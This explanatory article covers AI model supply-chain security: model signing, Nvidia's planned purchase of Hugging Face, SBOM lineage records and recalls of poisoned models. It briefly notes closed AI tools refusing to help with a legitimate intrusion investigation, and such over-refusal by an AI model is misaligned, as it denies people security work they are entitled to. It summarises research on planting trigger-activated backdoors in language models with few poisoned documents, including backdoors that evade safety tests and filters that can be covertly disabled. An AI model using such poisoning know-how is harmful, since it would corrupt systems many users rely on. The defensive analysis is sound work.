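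If OpenAI had signed the real model, a user who checked for OpenAI's identity would have caught the fake. The attacker couldn't have forged that signature, and copying the real one wouldn't have worked because its manifest wouldn't have listed the attacker's scripts. But the option in Nvidia's sample command for skills ignores unsigned files, so it would have let an exact copy of OpenAI's folder pass even with `loader.py` added.

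Few people following a download page's instructions will run a verification command first. A company can automate the check by allowing only models signed by approved publishers. If the washing-machine maker had done this, its systems would have rejected the fake even if nobody had noticed the unfamiliar name.

### The hub's part, and Nvidia's plan to buy it

CoSAI thinks hubs should verify signatures too, and suggests they could reject models with invalid signatures or files missing from the manifest. Hugging Face doesn't appear to check OMS signatures. In July 2025, OpenSSF listed NGC and Kaggle as hubs that had integrated OMS. IBM signs its Granite models, but IBM's *Signature verification* tells users to run the check themselves and calls the feature experimental.

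The Open Secure AI Alliance could push for such checks. Nvidia launched it in July 2026 with more than 100 other organisations, including Hugging Face, IBM and Microsoft. But its founding statement, Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, is mostly about giving defenders open AI models and tools. It mentions safetensors and signed software patches, but not model signing.

The same statement describes a recent intrusion at Hugging Face. Closed AI tools refused to help with the investigation, so the company used an open model, GLM 5.2, to analyse more than 17,000 actions. The statement doesn't say whether the intruders could have changed any models. If they could, users would have needed signatures that the publishers had made with keys the hub didn't control.

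In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced on 3 September that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. He promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder and would not require Nvidia's hardware. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that the purchase still needed regulatory clearance. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, summarises a Reuters report that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and harm rivals.

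Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models. Nvidia has released over 500 of them and says it is the largest contributor of open models and data there. If the deal goes through, Nvidia could bring its experience with NGC to a much larger site. Automatic signing and checking on Hugging Face would probably protect far more people than instructions for a command-line tool. Huang mentioned improving the platform's safety but didn't announce any plan for signatures.

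The purchase would also create a conflict of interest. Nvidia would decide which publishers count as verified, what happens to a competitor's model that fails a check, and how quickly to put a warning on one of its own models. A serious breach at Nvidia could expose both its signing keys and the site that tells users whether a signature is valid.

Users could still verify models without relying on Nvidia, because OMS signatures are separate files and the checking tool is open source. But they would need to get other publishers' keys or identities from outside the hub.

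## Tracking datasets and models, and responding to a poisoned one

Even if the consultancy's checkpoint is a safetensors file with a valid signature, the model could contain a backdoor learned from poisoned data during the lab's original training or the consultancy's retraining. Because the backdoor consists of ordinary weights, a file scanner can't find it.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

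*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' general assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If that were true, large models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute conducted the study.

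The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. These documents were designed to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

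The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but not with 100, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. If the attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of that data, they would have needed 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same average length.

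The team also tested retraining, the consultancy's step in the chain. They retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on examples that taught it to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. Without the trigger, the model still refused such requests, so an ordinary safety test would probably have missed the backdoor.

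These results don't mean that 250 web pages are enough to sabotage a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated backdoor might need more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from the original training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

An attack's success can depend on the share of training examples that are poisoned rather than the number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that made models fonder of Catholicism when a user mentioned Ronald Reagan. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000, so the researchers concluded that the share mattered. An attacker who needed a share anywhere near 40% would find it much easier to corrupt a small retraining dataset than a crawl of the web.

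*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily.

### Poison that looks harmless

A lab can try to filter out poisoned examples before training, but some contain nothing suspicious. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), researchers told a "teacher" model to answer in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The same model wrote similar lists for other users without that instruction.

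They then trained a "student" model on the lists. It kept answering in English when trained only on Michael's lists. When trained on both kinds, it answered in German if a prompt contained the name Michael, and in English for other names. The clean lists apparently helped it learn when to answer in German.

A reviewer would find no German in any of these lists. A lab might also test a suspicious batch by training a small model on it alone, but this test would have wrongly cleared Michael's lists. The experiment used only a few thousand poisoned lists and a harmless behaviour, so it doesn't show that the method would work in a web-scale dataset. Still, it makes it risky to assume that screening will catch everything. If a poisoned model gets through, defenders will need a way to find everyone who uses it.

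### What a bill of materials records

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists each component's producer, name, version, licence and hash, and shows which components contain which others. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out what the US cybersecurity agency and its partners in other countries expect of an SBOM. When a company learns of a flaw in a component, it should be able to search its SBOMs and find every affected program. If the component isn't listed, the company should be able to conclude that its programs are unaffected.

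An ordinary SBOM can meet these expectations and still be useless for tracing a poisoned model. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another component needs to operate. The consultancy's model has its own complete set of weights, so it can run without the lab's checkpoint or dataset, and its SBOM could therefore leave out both. CISA accepts that AI systems may need more fields, but it adds none and refers readers to separate G7 guidance.

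That guidance, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May, extends the SBOM to models and datasets. For a model, the group asks for the hash, licence, training methods and lineage, including any earlier model that the publisher retrained. For a dataset, it asks for the hash and licence, where the data came from, how the creator collected, processed and labelled it, and whether the dataset derives from another.

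A simplified record for the consultancy's model might look like this:

```
Model:         washer-chat, version 1.2
Producer:      the consultancy
Hash:          9f3c...
Derived from:  the lab's base model, hash 41d8...
Trained on:    call transcripts, version 7, hash c07e...
Training:      supervised fine-tuning
Licence:       commercial
```

The two most widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both hold this information. SPDX 3.0 has a relationship called `trainedOn`, which links a model to a dataset. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models and a "pedigree" section for listing a component's ancestors.

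The G7 guidance puts a model's lineage in its general description, along with its abilities and limitations. A publisher could follow it by writing "based on a popular open model", which a computer can't search reliably. The guidance also has a dependency field that can show that one component derives from another. To support recalls, publishers should record lineage in that field and include the parent model's hash.

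The G7's list is voluntary, but the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in the technical documentation of products with digital elements, as CISA notes. The working group warns that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself, and that organisations have to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Nvidia publishes SBOMs for its enterprise containers, which are packages that hold a program and the other software it needs to run. Nvidia reviews the SBOMs before each release, and customers can download them from the NGC Catalog as JSON files. Nvidia describes them as lists of software components and dependencies, and does not mention datasets or parent models. A customer could use one to check whether a container includes a vulnerable version of PyTorch, but probably not to find out what data the model inside was trained on.

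Nvidia says model signing "embeds essential metadata about the model's development, such as training data sources". The signature file mainly holds hashes, so these details would presumably have to be in a document that Nvidia signs along with the weights. Customers would need the details in a standard format to search them automatically.

### Recalling a poisoned dataset

Suppose one poisoned dataset went into three base models, other companies made ten retrained versions of each, and each version is used in ten applications. That makes 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 deployments, the same number of places as in Rohrer's illustration.

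The dataset's publisher discovers the poisoning and announces the dataset's hash. If all the records are complete and searchable, defenders can work down the chain:

1. They search for models trained on a dataset with that hash, and find the three base models.
2. They search for models that name one of those three as a parent, and find the 30 retrained versions.
3. They search for applications that contain one of the 30, and find all 300 deployments.

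Now suppose that the records for six of the 30 retrained versions don't list a parent. The second search finds only the other 24, and the third finds 24 × 10 = 240 deployments. The remaining 60 deployments go on running the poisoned models. Their owners may have perfect records of their own applications, but the parent is missing from a record that someone else keeps.

A gap does more damage near the start of the chain:

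| Missing information | Deployments missed |
|---|---|
| One application's record doesn't name its model | 1 |
| One retrained model's record doesn't name its parent | 10 |
| One base model's record doesn't name the dataset | 100 |

CISA advises SBOM authors to state whether a missing detail is unknown or deliberately withheld. If the six records were marked "parent unknown", a search could flag them, and the owners of the 60 deployments would know to ask their suppliers. A badly designed search tool may report those deployments as safe if the field is blank.

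The search can also find too many models. One of the labs may have filtered out the poisoned documents before training, or a later round of training may have weakened the backdoor. The 300 deployments are therefore only candidates for investigation, and some may be harmless.

### Whether the records are true

These searches rely on what publishers say about their own models. The consultancy might forget which checkpoint it started from, or hide the parent model because its licence forbids commercial use. Even an honest company may not know its model's full history. A 2026 report by Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at Oxford found that organisations increasingly rely on outside models, libraries and cloud services, which makes provenance hard to trace.

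The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), which lists Rohrer among its contributors, warns that a model's provenance record may be missing, wrong or deliberately altered to hide an attack. It recommends that trusted build systems generate the record during training, in a form that people can't secretly change, and that companies refuse to deploy models without one.

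For training data, CoSAI wants a list of every source, with its version, origin and hash, and of every step developers took to process the data. It also wants a protected record of how much each source contributes to training. In its example, 80% of the data comes from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who secretly raised the forums' share could give any poisoned forum data more influence without changing any documents.

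CoSAI calls provenance records one of the most effective defences against data poisoning, which seems too strong for data from the open web. If an attacker posted 250 poisoned pages and a lab collected them, an accurate record would list all 250 with the right addresses and hashes. The lab could use the record to remove them later, but only after somebody had worked out which were poisoned. Provenance is a better defence against tampering inside the lab, because the lab can tell that a dataset has changed if it no longer matches its recorded hash.

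In November 2025 CoSAI proposed that organisations adopt model signing in stages. According to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), they would start with basic signatures, then link signatures to record lineage, and later add signed statements and rules about which models to accept. With linked signatures, the consultancy could sign a statement that its model descends from the lab's signed checkpoint. The consultancy could still lie or leave out a dataset, but it couldn't easily deny having made the claim.

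### Repairing 300 deployments

Repairing the models takes much longer than patching OpenSSH because each company in the chain has to wait for the one before it. The recall would need three new base models, then 30 new retrained versions, and then tests of all 300 applications. The tests are needed because a retrained model may answer differently even on subjects unrelated to the poison.

Good records can sometimes greatly reduce the work of repair. If the poison came from the consultancy's call transcripts, the lab's base model is unaffected. The consultancy can remove the bad transcripts and retrain from that model, and only its own ten deployments need the replacement. This requires the consultancy to have kept earlier versions of the transcripts and recorded which version it used.

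Developers would prefer to remove the backdoor from the existing weights, and more training on clean data sometimes helps. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier training. The researchers could measure this because they knew the trigger, but a company that didn't know it would have trouble telling whether the backdoor was gone.

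The guardrails Rohrer suggested as a stopgap would work better against some backdoors than others. An output filter could catch gibberish or unexpected German even if nobody knew the trigger, because the output is obviously wrong. It could also catch some answers to harmful requests, but it would be much less useful against bad advice that sounds plausible.

Filters are also part of the supply chain. CoSAI points out that each one has its own dependencies and updates, and that an attacker who controls a filter could turn it off for chosen users or queries while it appears to work normally. The company would need to record its filters the same way as its models. In the recall example, the owners of the 60 missed deployments wouldn't know they needed a filter.

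### Whether a poisoned model should have a CVE number

People handling a recall need a shared name for the problem. CVE numbers serve this purpose for software, but Nvidia's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that they usually don't suit models.

Nvidia argues that CVE numbers should track specific weaknesses that somebody can fix, and that most attacks on models don't exploit one. For example, an attacker may copy a model's behaviour by asking it a huge number of questions, or use an adversarial prompt to get a forbidden answer. Nearly any model is open to such attacks if users have unrestricted access, so defenders would learn little from a CVE number for one particular model. The developers of an application that uses the model can limit access and check the outputs, so any CVE number should be assigned to the application. Nvidia compares this with SQL injection,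 in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The database works as designed, and the fault is in the application that passed on the query unchecked.

When a malicious pickle runs code, Nvidia likewise attributes the flaw to the file format or the framework that loaded the file. The CVE system treated the flaws in Transformers4Rec and NeMo the same way.

The title overstates the argument, however, because Nvidia makes an exception for deliberate poisoning. A backdoor in a particular set of weights is a specific, reproducible fault, and Nvidia accepts that such a model "may warrant CVE-level tracking". It adds that checks on provenance and authenticity often address the problem better.

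Those checks serve a different purpose from a CVE number. Provenance can show that a model was built from the poisoned dataset, but the owners of 300 deployments still need to know that the dataset has a fault and that they are all discussing the same one. Under the G7 guidance, an SBOM for AI should also link to databases of known vulnerabilities in the model or system. Someone has to maintain those databases, whether or not the entries have CVE numbers.

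Nvidia's doubts about numbering individual models are still partly justified. In the recall example, numbering the three base models and 30 retrained versions separately would create 33 entries for one fault, and more would be needed whenever someone made another version. A single entry for the poisoned dataset, or for a base model if the poisoning began there, would be easier to manage. Defenders could then use lineage records to find the models derived from it.

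Software suppliers already have a format, called Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), for saying whether a known flaw affects their product. Model publishers could do something similar for the single entry. A publisher that could prove it trained on a version of the dataset from before the poisoning could safely declare its model unaffected. This would be much harder for a publisher that trained on the poisoned version, since failing to trigger a backdoor in testing doesn't prove that the model has none.
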